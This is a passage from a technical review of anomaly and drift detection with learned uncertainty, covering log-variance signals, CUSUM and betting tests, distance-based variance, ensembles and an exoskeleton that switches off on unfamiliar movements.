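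At a drift of 0.05 per step, Hopper also fell after 25 steps on average, and no detector raised an alarm. The detectors needed about 50 steps of distorted readings. Some of this delay arises because one detector averages over 50 steps, but the percentile detector uses only five and did not respond either. Hopper is also fragile, and fell in about half of the runs even with almost no drift.

No detector found the periodic drift at any value of ε. Hong argues that the positive and negative distortions cancel over each cycle, so the prediction error contains no information about them. This is doubtful because the error is squared, and squared errors cannot cancel since they are never negative.

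The two kinds of drift also differ greatly in size. Linear drift reaches 700ε over the 700 steps after it begins, while periodic drift never exceeds ε. At ε = 0.01, where Hong compares them directly, linear drift peaks at 7 and periodic drift at 0.01. A linear drift of only 0.0007 per step reaches 0.5, the size of the strongest periodic drift, by the end of a run. That rate is within the range of thresholds for three of the robots and far below Hopper's. The experiment therefore shows only that moderate oscillations escaped detection, and larger ones might be detected.

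The Walker2d results are also hard to reconcile with this. The detectors raised alarms in 12% to 44% of the runs with almost no linear drift, which Hong counts as false alarms. The same false alarms should have appeared in the runs with periodic drift, but Hong reports detection rates close to zero there.

An earlier signal from the log-variance would be valuable in two cases from the study: drifts just below the threshold and robots that fail within 25 steps. One could add a variance head to the same world models and check whether it responds sooner than the error does.

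### Uncertainty that changes before accuracy

The best evidence that uncertainty can change before accuracy comes from classifiers. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Early Concept Drift Detection via Prediction Uncertainty*, introduced the Prediction Uncertainty Index, which the AAAI conference published in 2025. For an input x with true class y, the index is

u = 1 − f_y(x)

where f_y(x) is the probability that the classifier assigns to the true class. Suppose a classifier with two classes normally gives the true class a probability of 0.9, and after a change only 0.7. It still gets every answer right, so its accuracy remains 100%, but the index has risen from 0.1 to 0.3. Accuracy falls only once the probability drops below 0.5.

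Lu and colleagues prove two theorems about histograms of the index. They keep correct and incorrect predictions in separate bins.

1. If two stretches of data have identical histograms, they also have the same error rate.
2. Two stretches can have the same error rate but different histograms.

The first theorem follows almost directly from how the histogram is built, since its bins give the share of incorrect predictions. The proof of the second uses an example of two stretches with the same 50% error rate. In one, half of the values lie below 0.1 and half above 0.9. In the other, half lie between 0.1 and 0.2 and half between 0.8 and 0.9. Together, the theorems establish that the full histogram contains at least as much information as the error rate, but not that the histogram changes first or that a detector with limited data will notice the change sooner.

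Their detector splits the recent data into an older and a newer part at every possible point and compares their histograms with a chi-square test, which checks whether the difference is larger than chance would explain. It raises an alarm if the smallest p-value is below a threshold. Because it runs many tests without correcting for their number, its overall false-alarm rate is higher than the threshold.

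The team compared three versions of the new method, with thresholds of 0.1, 0.001 and 0.00001, against seven older detectors on eight datasets with three types of classifier. When the classifiers kept learning from new data, one of the three versions ranked first in 17 of the 24 cases, though entering three versions gave the new method more chances to win. On one artificial dataset, a neural network's accuracy ranged from 77.4% to 82.8% depending on the version, compared with 80.7% for the best older detector.

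These scores measure the classifier's accuracy when it adapts after each alarm. The team did not report how long the detectors took to respond, so the results support the claim of early detection only indirectly. All the datasets except the image one also arrived in blocks of 1,000 examples, so no detector could respond in less than one block.

The index also differs from a predicted log-variance because it requires the true class. Its nearest equivalent in a forecasting model is the Gaussian NLL, which also measures how improbable the observed value was under the model's prediction. The study therefore supports monitoring the distribution of the NLL more strongly than monitoring the log-variance alone.

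Other kinds of uncertainty can stay uninformative until it is too late to act. *Last Step Matters* (2026) tested whether an AI agent's uncertainty predicts failure on long tasks. Halfway through the task, none of five measures had a mean AUROC above 0.60 across 15 combinations of model and benchmark, and 90% of the way through, all were still below 0.70. The best measure, the confidence the agent expressed in words, reached 0.85 only at the end. Combining the measures did not help.

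### A warning before a collision

A warning that comes after the first sign of trouble can still prevent harm. De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026), in *Forecasting the Past*, tested this with a simulated car. Their network takes the first half of a vehicle's recent path and predicts the second half, which has already happened, so the program can compute the prediction error immediately. The program's score is the size of the gradient of the loss at the last layer, which measures how much the network's internal representation would have to change to fit the path.

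The team took the score one second before each of 1,000 collisions and compared it with scores from 1,000 safe runs. The AUROC was 96% at intersections and roundabouts, and 99.9% when merging. An autoencoder's reconstruction error also reached 99.9% when merging but only 64% at intersections. One second is five steps of the simulated controller and may be enough time to brake at low speed. The car's path may already have been abnormal by then, so the result does not show that the score rose before an ordinary residual would have.

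On recordings of real traffic from new cities and in new weather, the gradient had an AUROC of 71%, while the loss itself had 51%, barely better than chance. This loss is the negative log-likelihood of a mixture of Gaussians, so a likelihood score that included predicted variances gave almost no sign of the shift here. On a second set of recordings, the gradient was often smaller for unfamiliar paths, so an alarm for high values could fail there.

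### Delay at a fixed false-alarm rate

Any detector can be fast if it raises enough false alarms. To compare two signals fairly, one has to set their thresholds so that both raise false alarms equally often, and then measure how long each takes to respond. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, use the two standard quantities:

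- The average run length is the mean time to a false alarm when nothing changes.
- The expected detection delay is the mean time from the change to the alarm, counting only runs without an alarm before the change.

By this definition, the delay cannot be negative. If a signal responds to a precursor, its alarm comes before the official start of the attack and counts as a false alarm. A test of early warning therefore has to examine the period before each attack separately.

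How a detector combines successive values can matter more than which signal it uses. The simplest rule raises an alarm when a single value exceeds a threshold. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up small deviations instead. If z is the current value, measured in standard deviations from its normal mean, the rule is

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − k)

with an alarm when S exceeds a limit h. The constant k makes the sum drift back to zero during normal operation.

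This example assumes a log-variance that normally has a standard deviation of 0.4, one reading per second, and an allowance of one false alarm a day. If the values are independent and Gaussian, a single-value threshold has to be 4.23 standard deviations above the mean. For CUSUM with k = 0.5, a standard approximation gives h = 9.5. The last two columns give the average number of seconds to an alarm after a lasting rise.

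| Rise in the log-variance | Increase in predicted σ | Single-value threshold | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 22% | 1,600 | 19 |
| 0.8 | 49% | 78 | 7 |
| 1.6 | 123% | 2.4 | 3 |

CUSUM is more than 80 times as fast at detecting a small but lasting rise, though slightly slower for a large one. It can also be applied to the residual, so a fair test should use it on both signals. In the example of the slowly drifting sensor, a CUSUM tuned to that drift would detect the bias in the residuals after about 320 seconds. A variance head that responded as soon as the sensor left its range, at 50 seconds, would give a much earlier signal.

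Real readings are rarely independent, and their errors change with the state of the machine. In Hong's experiments, CUSUM raised false alarms in more than 95% of the runs without drift. An engineer should therefore set the threshold from long recordings of normal operation rather than rely on the formula. Li and colleagues address part of this problem by estimating from normal runs how much more their score varies than theory predicts, then raising the threshold by that factor. They also give a formula for the expected delay, the time needed to accumulate a fixed amount of information about the fault. If the information per step stays constant over time, a fault half as large takes four times as long to detect. Pooling data from several identical robots with the same fault divides the delay by the number of robots.

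Zhou and colleagues use a test based on betting, which can change what it looks for as data arrive. At each step, an imaginary bettor chooses a function that should give higher values after the change. The return r is the function's value for the new observation minus its average over a set of normal examples. If nothing has changed, the average return is zero, so the bettor cannot expect to make money. In one version, the wealth follows

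M_t = (1 + M_{t−1})(1 + λr_t)

where λ limits the size of the bet. One new unit of money enters at each step, so without a change the expected wealth after t steps is t. An alarm at a wealth of 86,400 therefore gives an average of at least 86,400 steps between false alarms, or one day at one reading per second. If every reading after a change increased the wealth by 10%, an alarm would follow after 95 readings.

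This guarantee is exact only if the normal average is known exactly. With a finite set of normal examples it is approximate, though 30 examples were enough in the team's experiments. The team tested the method on restaurant reviews, photographs of birds, and clinical notes drafted by an AI system before and after a software update. Monitors that kept updating their measure detected the changes faster than monitors with a fixed measure, at the same false-alarm level. However, the method assumes independent observations, and 30 successive boiler readings would cover only half a minute of operation.

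In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) compared detectors that judge a single image with detectors that test a window of 16, 32 or 64 images. In the shift they report in most detail, the single-image detectors took only 0.1 to 3.7 milliseconds but had AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.77. The window tests generally became more reliable as the window grew, and one of them worked well with 16 images. The published times leave out the wait for the window to fill, which at one reading per second would add 16 to 64 seconds, far more than the computation takes.

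### An experiment to test the early-signal claim

The HAI recordings contain what is needed to test whether the log-variance gives early warning. The experiment would have six steps:

1. Choose one version of the recordings and divide the normal data into three parts, for training, for setting thresholds and for checking false alarms.
2. Train the same forecasting model with the Gaussian NLL and with the loss of Hammami and colleagues, several times each.
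3. At every step, compute the log-variance, the squared residual, the normalised residual and the NLL from past and current readings only. Apply both a single-value threshold and CUSUM to each.
4. Set every threshold to give one false alarm a day on normal data. Version 21.03 has 352 hours of it, so if a third goes to this step, the threshold will rest on about five false alarms.
5. For each attack, record when it starts, when each score first raises an alarm, and when the plant leaves its safe operating range.
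6. Report the difference between the alarm times of the log-variance and the best residual score, separately for abrupt, gradual and replayed attacks.

If the timing argument is right, the log-variance will not rise before the error in abrupt attacks that affect a monitored sensor immediately. It might do so in gradual attacks, which Hammami and colleagues say the recordings include. With 25 attacks in the test and no ties, the log-variance would have to rise first in at least 18 for the result to be significant at the usual 5% level. There may be too few gradual attacks to reach that number, so the experimenter could add artificial drifts at known rates, as Hong did.

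Alarms in the ten minutes before an attack need to be compared with the number expected by chance. At one false alarm a day, about 0.7% of these periods would contain one, so we would expect fewer than one across 25 attacks. Several such alarms would therefore suggest real precursors, unless the plant's scheduled set-point changes fell in the same periods.

The experiment should also include fixed limits on each sensor. If these limits or a CUSUM of the residuals respond just as early, the plant does not need a variance head for early warning.

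## Can a model be built whose variance rises away from its training data?

A model's predicted variance can be made to rise away from its training data, either by building the rise into the variance formula or by training the network on artificial unfamiliar inputs. Disagreement among several networks often gives a similar signal, though it can fail on inputs that fall in a gap between familiar ones. Fitting the variance head on held-out data mostly corrects the scale of the variance and does little to improve it on unfamiliar inputs. Of these methods, only disagreement has much of a track record on real detection tasks.

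### Distance to stored points

Detlefsen and colleagues dealt with the variance that stayed low outside the data by adding a rule that does not depend on how the network extrapolates. Their program stores up to 500 points that represent the training inputs. It places them with k-means, an algorithm that finds the centres of clusters, and adjusts them during training. For a new input x, it measures the distance δ to the nearest stored point and blends two variances:

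σ²(x) = (1 − ν) · σ²_net(x) + ν · η

Here σ²_net is the network's own variance, η is a high value that the designer fixes in advance, and ν is a weight that grows with distance:

ν = 1 / (1 + exp(6.91 − δ/γ))

The constant γ sets the distance scale. The values in this table hold if the network predicts a variance of 0.01 everywhere and η is 1.

| Distance to the nearest stored point | Weight ν | Variance | Log-variance |
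|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.011 | −4.51 |
| 2γ | 0.007 | 0.017 | −4.06 |
| 4γ | 0.052 | 0.061 | −2.79 |
| 6.91γ | 0.500 | 0.505 | −0.68 |
| 10γ | 0.957 | 0.957 | −0.04 |

The log-variance rises early. At a distance of 4γ, where η has a weight of only 5%, it is already 1.8 above the network's own value of −4.61.

If the constant η is lower than the variance of the noisiest normal state, the blend lowers the variance of unfamiliar inputs that resemble that state. If the constant γ is too large, the variance starts rising too far from the stored points to catch near-OOD inputs. The team start with γ at 1.5, which puts the halfway point 10.4 units from the nearest stored point, and try to reduce it during training.

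They compared six methods on their artificial curve, including an ensemble of five networks and a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose variance normally rises with distance from the data. Only their own network followed the changing noise, avoided underestimating it and predicted a high variance outside the data. But besides the distance rule, that network included three other changes to the training and the loss. When the team tested the four changes separately on real datasets, two of the others improved the likelihood most. Those tests measured the fit to new data from the same source, so they provide little evidence about the distance rule.

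The full method took about as long to train as an ordinary network on 506 rows, but about 18 times as long on 515,345 rows. Most of the extra time went on finding the neighbours of every training point, a step the distance rule does not need. The experiments did not include anomaly detection.

The larger problem is that distance is hard to interpret when an input has many values. Suppose the values of normal inputs vary independently around one stored point, each with a standard deviation of 1. If a fault then shifts three readings of one sensor by 3 standard deviations each, the squared distance increases by 27 on average.

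| Input | Values | Standard deviation of the normal squared distance | Effect of the fault, in those standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor, three readings | 3 | 2.4 | 11 |
| 16 sensors, three readings | 48 | 9.8 | 2.8 |
| Small colour image | 3,072 | 78 | 0.3 |
| 16 sensors, 320 readings | 5,120 | 101 | 0.3 |

The same fault is obvious with one sensor but nearly invisible in a long window. If it lasted for all 320 readings, it would add 2,880 to the squared distance, or 28 standard deviations. A long window therefore works well for slow faults but hides brief ones. This is still true when readings are correlated, as real ones are, although the numbers change.

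Plain distance can also be large between inputs that mean the same thing. Two recordings of the same healthy pump vibration can be far apart if one starts half a cycle later, and so can a photograph and a copy shifted sideways by a few pixels. Detlefsen and colleagues warn that their method may not suit data with many dimensions and suggest a learned measure of distance as a possible solution.

They also applied the method to variational autoencoders, measuring distance between compact codes instead of between images with thousands of pixels. Both an ordinary decoder and theirs gave low variance near the codes of the training data, but farther away the ordinary decoder's variance was arbitrary and theirs was high. The variance would still be low for an anomaly that the encoder maps close to those codes, as may happen with small lesions in X-rays.

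### Training on artificial unfamiliar inputs

A variance head behaves arbitrarily away from its data because no training takes place there. *Robust uncertainty estimates with out-of-distribution pseudo-inputs training* proposes to supply the missing training with artificial inputs. The method has four steps:

1. Fit a density model to the training inputs.
2. Copy training inputs and move each copy, in a few small steps, in the direction in which the density falls fastest.
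3. Train the mean on the real data and then freeze it.
4. Train the variance on the real data and the artificial inputs together.

The network predicts a distribution over the variance instead of a single number. The correct value of y at an artificial input is unknown, so the loss there has no residual, only a KL divergence that pulls the predicted distribution towards one the designer has chosen. Because the mean no longer changes at this stage, the artificial inputs cannot make the predictions worse, as they could in some earlier methods.

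The artificial inputs should lie just outside the training data. The team measured how far the network's output on unfamiliar inputs was from the chosen distribution, so lower figures are better.

| Artificial inputs | Power-plant data | White-wine data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.655 | 1.719 |
| Just outside the training data | 0.019 | 0.072 |
| Far away | 0.023 | 0.941 |

Training on artificial inputs at the edge of the data seems to control the variance farther out as well, whereas training on inputs far from the data can leave the variance near it uncontrolled. This is encouraging for anomaly detection because it suggests that the artificial inputs need not resemble every possible fault.

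However, these figures do not show that the variance rose. For the benchmark datasets, the team set the target to match the network's squared errors in an earlier training run. A network that hit this target exactly would predict about the same variance for an unfamiliar input as it does on average for familiar ones, so an alarm on the log-variance would not go off. An engineer who wants an alarm has to choose a higher target, just as with η.

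The same work directly compares two remedies, which is rare. On 12 datasets, the team removed the middle third of an input variable's values from the training data and tested on the gap. The network of Detlefsen and colleagues had the best likelihood on three datasets and statistically tied for best on seven more. The network trained on artificial inputs was best on one and tied on six. An ordinary variance head and an ensemble were never best or tied, but this was also true without the gap. Likelihood also depends on the residual, so these results are only indirect evidence about the variance.

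The team trained a variational autoencoder on pictures of clothing and found that its likelihoods clearly separated them from handwritten digits. Two features of this test limit its usefulness to a plant operator. The team let the target variance grow with the distance to the nearest cluster centre, so the method still relied on a form of the distance rule. They also retrained the encoder on the digits before scoring them, and a plant operator has no collection of anomalies to retrain on.

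The method adds a modest amount of computation, about 26% more training time for the image models. Its main weakness is the density model. If that model is too coarse to represent the gap between two operating states, the artificial inputs may never fall in the gap. If it doesn't capture the relation between a valve and a pressure sensor, the inputs may never include an open valve with the wrong pressure. The team found that even coarse density models helped a great deal, but warned against using the method as a black box.

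The KL term in Hammami and colleagues' loss pushes up the variance on normal windows, where it should be low. Applying the term only to artificial windows would push up the variance where that is useful. Detection might still be poor, however. Jin and colleagues trained a variance to rise on injected anomalies, but their average results were weak.

### Disagreement among several networks

The total variance of several networks is the average of their predicted variances plus the variance of their predicted means, which measures their disagreement. This invented example with five networks shows why the two parts should be kept separate.

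| Situation | σ of each network | Five predicted means | Average variance | Disagreement | Log of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady running | 0.1 | 0.49, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.00004 | −4.60 |
| Start-up | 0.5 | 0.46, 0.48, 0.50, 0.52, 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.0008 | −1.38 |
| Unfamiliar input, networks differ | 0.1 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.08 | −2.41 |
| Unfamiliar input, networks agree | 0.1 | 0.49, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.00004 | −4.60 |

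The total is higher during an ordinary start-up than on the unfamiliar input in the third row, so an alarm on the total would go off for the wrong event. The disagreement alone, however, is 100 times as large on the unfamiliar input as during start-up. An operator should therefore monitor the two parts separately. In the spacecraft study, disagreement separated the levels of sensor disturbance much better than the log-variance did.

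The last row is the weak point because networks trained on the same data can agree and all be wrong. This can happen in a gap between clusters of training data, if the networks all fit a similar smooth curve from one cluster to the other. In the image benchmark of Gustafsson and colleagues, disagreement among five networks flagged about 12% of the cell images in the gap, assuming the counts are evenly spread and the alarm rate on familiar images is 5%. The same calculation gives 59% for the chairs. The 100 small networks of Müller and colleagues behaved differently between their two training points, but a little noise in the training inputs made them predictable there. Disagreement in a gap depends on how much freedom the training data leave the networks, which is hard to know in advance.

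Networks that all copy their input, like the autoencoders trained on photographs and tested on house numbers, have the same problem. Five networks also take about five times as much compute to train and run as one.

### Ensembles of generative models

Two older methods applied disagreement to the likelihood of the whole input. Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, trained five generative models from different starting weights and computed a score called the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion:

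WAIC(x) = average of log p(x) − variance of log p(x)

The average and variance are calculated across the five models, and a low score suggests an anomaly. For example, if three models give a normal input log-likelihoods of −99, −100 and −101, its score is −100.7. If they give a foreign input −80, −90 and −100, its average is higher, but its larger variance lowers the score to −156.7. The variance term can correct for the misleadingly high likelihoods that Nalisnick and colleagues described, which averaging alone did not.

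| Training data | Tested against | AUROC, one model | AUROC, WAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | House numbers | 0.075 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Celebrity faces | 0.756 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | CIFAR-10 photographs, upside down | 0.506 | 0.504 |
| Clothing pictures | Handwritten digits | 0.423 | 0.766 |
| Normal card payments | Fraudulent card payments | 0.946 | 0.947 |

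Only the last row is about anomalies in the everyday sense, and the ensemble added almost nothing there. The good results on images puzzled Choi and colleagues, because their theory gave no reason to expect them.

The results did not carry over to other models. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato (2019), in *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection*, rebuilt WAIC with their own variational autoencoders and compared it with a new method. Instead of one set of decoder weights, they collected many sets that were all plausible given the training data, and in the version below they did the same for the encoder. For a new input, they divided each model's likelihood by the sum over all models to get weights w_m, and computed

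D = 1 / Σ w_m²

If the input is equally likely under all the models, D equals the number of models. If one model has nearly all the weight, D is close to 1, which suggests an unfamiliar input. With two models, for example, weights of 0.5 and 0.5 give a D of 2, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 1.22.

| Training images | Unfamiliar images | AUROC, likelihood | AUROC, WAIC | AUROC, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Handwritten digits | 0.557 | 0.541 | 0.921 |
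| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.574 | 0.293 | 0.814 |
| Eight kinds of clothing | The other two kinds | 0.565 | 0.446 | 0.683 |

Here WAIC was worse than the plain likelihood on all three tests. The second row swaps the training and test sets of the earlier result on house numbers and uses different models, so it is not a replication. The first row uses the same datasets and general type of model as before, yet WAIC fell from 0.766 to 0.541. WAIC evidently depends on details of the models that an engineer could not check without examples of anomalies. D did better, but only modestly so on unfamiliar kinds of clothing, the closest of the three to a near OOD test.

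### An exoskeleton that switches itself off

Tourk, Galoaa and colleagues (2025) compared disagreement directly with a GAN discriminator in *Uncertainty-Aware Ankle Exoskeleton Control*. An ankle exoskeleton is a motorised boot that helps the wearer walk. A controller trained only on walking and jogging may push at the wrong moment when the wearer jumps or sits down, so the team wanted the exoskeleton to switch off during unfamiliar movements.

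The training data for every detector were sensor readings from nine people who walked and jogged on a treadmill. The main detector consists of seven networks that each predict the gait phase (how far each leg is through its stride) from one second of readings. Its score is the variance of the seven predictions, which measures only the disagreement between the networks, as there is no variance head. Other networks predict an artificial target that is calculated from correlations between the sensors and needs no gait measurements. The remaining detectors are the discriminator of a GAN, an autoencoder that flags unusual codes, and a one-class support vector machine, an older method that draws a boundary around the normal data.

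Each threshold was set so that 0.5% of the training scores exceeded it. The table shows the results for three new people, and its last column is derived from the team's published figures.

| Score | AUROC | Unfamiliar movements flagged | Familiar movements flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement about gait phase | 0.993 | 96.2% | 3.9% |
| Disagreement about the artificial target | 0.988 | 99.4% | 28.5% |
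| One-class support vector machine | 0.982 | 98.2% | 13.1% |
| GAN discriminator | 0.929 | 68.7% | 5.7% |
| Autoencoder codes | 0.909 | 94.7% | 36.2% |

Disagreement about gait phase clearly beat the discriminator, which classed jogging as unfamiliar although the training data contained plenty of it. The discriminator's results also changed a lot with the training settings. The support vector machine came close to the best AUROC without any neural network, but the team had to tune it with examples of unfamiliar movements. It did no better than chance with the default value of one constant.

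The comparison applies only partly to Hammami and colleagues' detector, because their critic scores a generated sample, while Tourk and colleagues' discriminator scored the measured readings. Tourk and colleagues also did not test a predicted variance. Adding a variance head to their seven gait networks would have been a simple way to compare the two signals.

The last column shows false alarm rates between 3.9% and 36.2%, far above the team's target of 0.5%. Part of the increase may come from setting the threshold on data that the models had already fitted, and part from the new people, whose data is a harmless distribution shift.

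Disagreement about gait phase also worked on an outdoor course with three more people, with an AUROC of 0.943. It did worst on a flight of unusually shallow stairs, probably because they resembled the ramps in the training data. The boot took 0.33 seconds on average to stop helping after an unfamiliar movement began, mostly because the program smoothed the score over half a second. A small computer ran all seven networks fast enough for the system to update 105 times a second, so an ensemble's computing demands need not rule it out.

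### Fitting the variance head after training

Jordahn and colleagues leave a trained network unchanged and fit small variance heads to its errors on held-out data. Each head is linear and takes its input from a different layer. The final prediction is a mixture of Gaussians that share one mean, so its variance is the average of the heads' variances.

Fitting the variance head to held-out errors prevents the collapse in variance described earlier. If a network has memorised its training data but typically misses new values by 0.1, the head learns a variance near 0.01 instead of zero. Held-out errors also differ from input to input, so the head can learn where the network is less accurate.

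The method takes little compute and needs little data. For one molecular property, 200 held-out examples, about 0.2% of the size of the training set, were enough for it to beat networks that had learned the mean and variance together. Heads on the middle layers generally did better than a head on the last layer, perhaps because the last layer may have discarded information that wasn't needed to predict the mean. The team also added heads to two chemistry models trained on 100 million molecules, which would take too much compute to retrain. Replacing a constant variance with the predicted one lowered the average NLL from 0.29 to −1.36 for one model and from −0.35 to −1.94 for the other.

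The method achieved these gains on familiar kinds of molecule. On out-of-distribution inputs, it only matched networks trained in the usual way. This is unsurprising, because the held-out data come from the same source as the training data and add no constraint on the variance elsewhere. The output of a single linear head cannot rise in every direction away from the data. The combined output of several heads might, if one rises where another falls, but nothing in the fitting favours this.

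An engineer could make the held-out data less familiar. If a factory makes ten products, the engineer could train the mean on nine of them and fit the variance to errors on both the tenth and new data from the nine, then repeat this, leaving out each product in turn. The heads would then learn from errors on products left out of the mean's training. They might predict a high variance for an eleventh product, but there would still be no reason to expect them to respond to a forged sensor reading.

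### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Condition for an unfamiliar input to raise the signal | Extra computation | Evidence on detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to stored points | It lies farther from the stored points than normal inputs do | Small for the distance rule; large for the full method on big datasets | None on anomalies; works on an artificial curve |
| Artificial unfamiliar inputs | The network extends what it learned at the edge of the data to this input | About 26% more training time for images | Digits against clothing, with a retrained encoder |
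| Several networks | The networks extrapolate differently | Roughly one extra training and run per network | Good on gyroscope faults and body movements; almost no gain on card fraud |
| Heads fitted after training | The held-out data contain similar shifts | Very small | On a par with ordinary variance heads |

A good distance or density model can also be used directly as an anomaly score. In the cell-counting experiment, this worked in the gap where the predicted variance failed. Feeding a distance into the variance adds no information about the anomaly and mixes the distance signal with the ordinary noise level. However, it widens the model's prediction intervals on unfamiliar inputs, which is useful to anyone who acts on the predictions.

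In a detector that flags readings outside a predicted interval, however, wider intervals can hide an attack. If readings are scaled from 0 to 1, a variance of 1 and κ = 2 would put every possible reading inside the interval around any prediction in that range. A designer who adds such a remedy therefore has to add a separate alarm for the log-variance.
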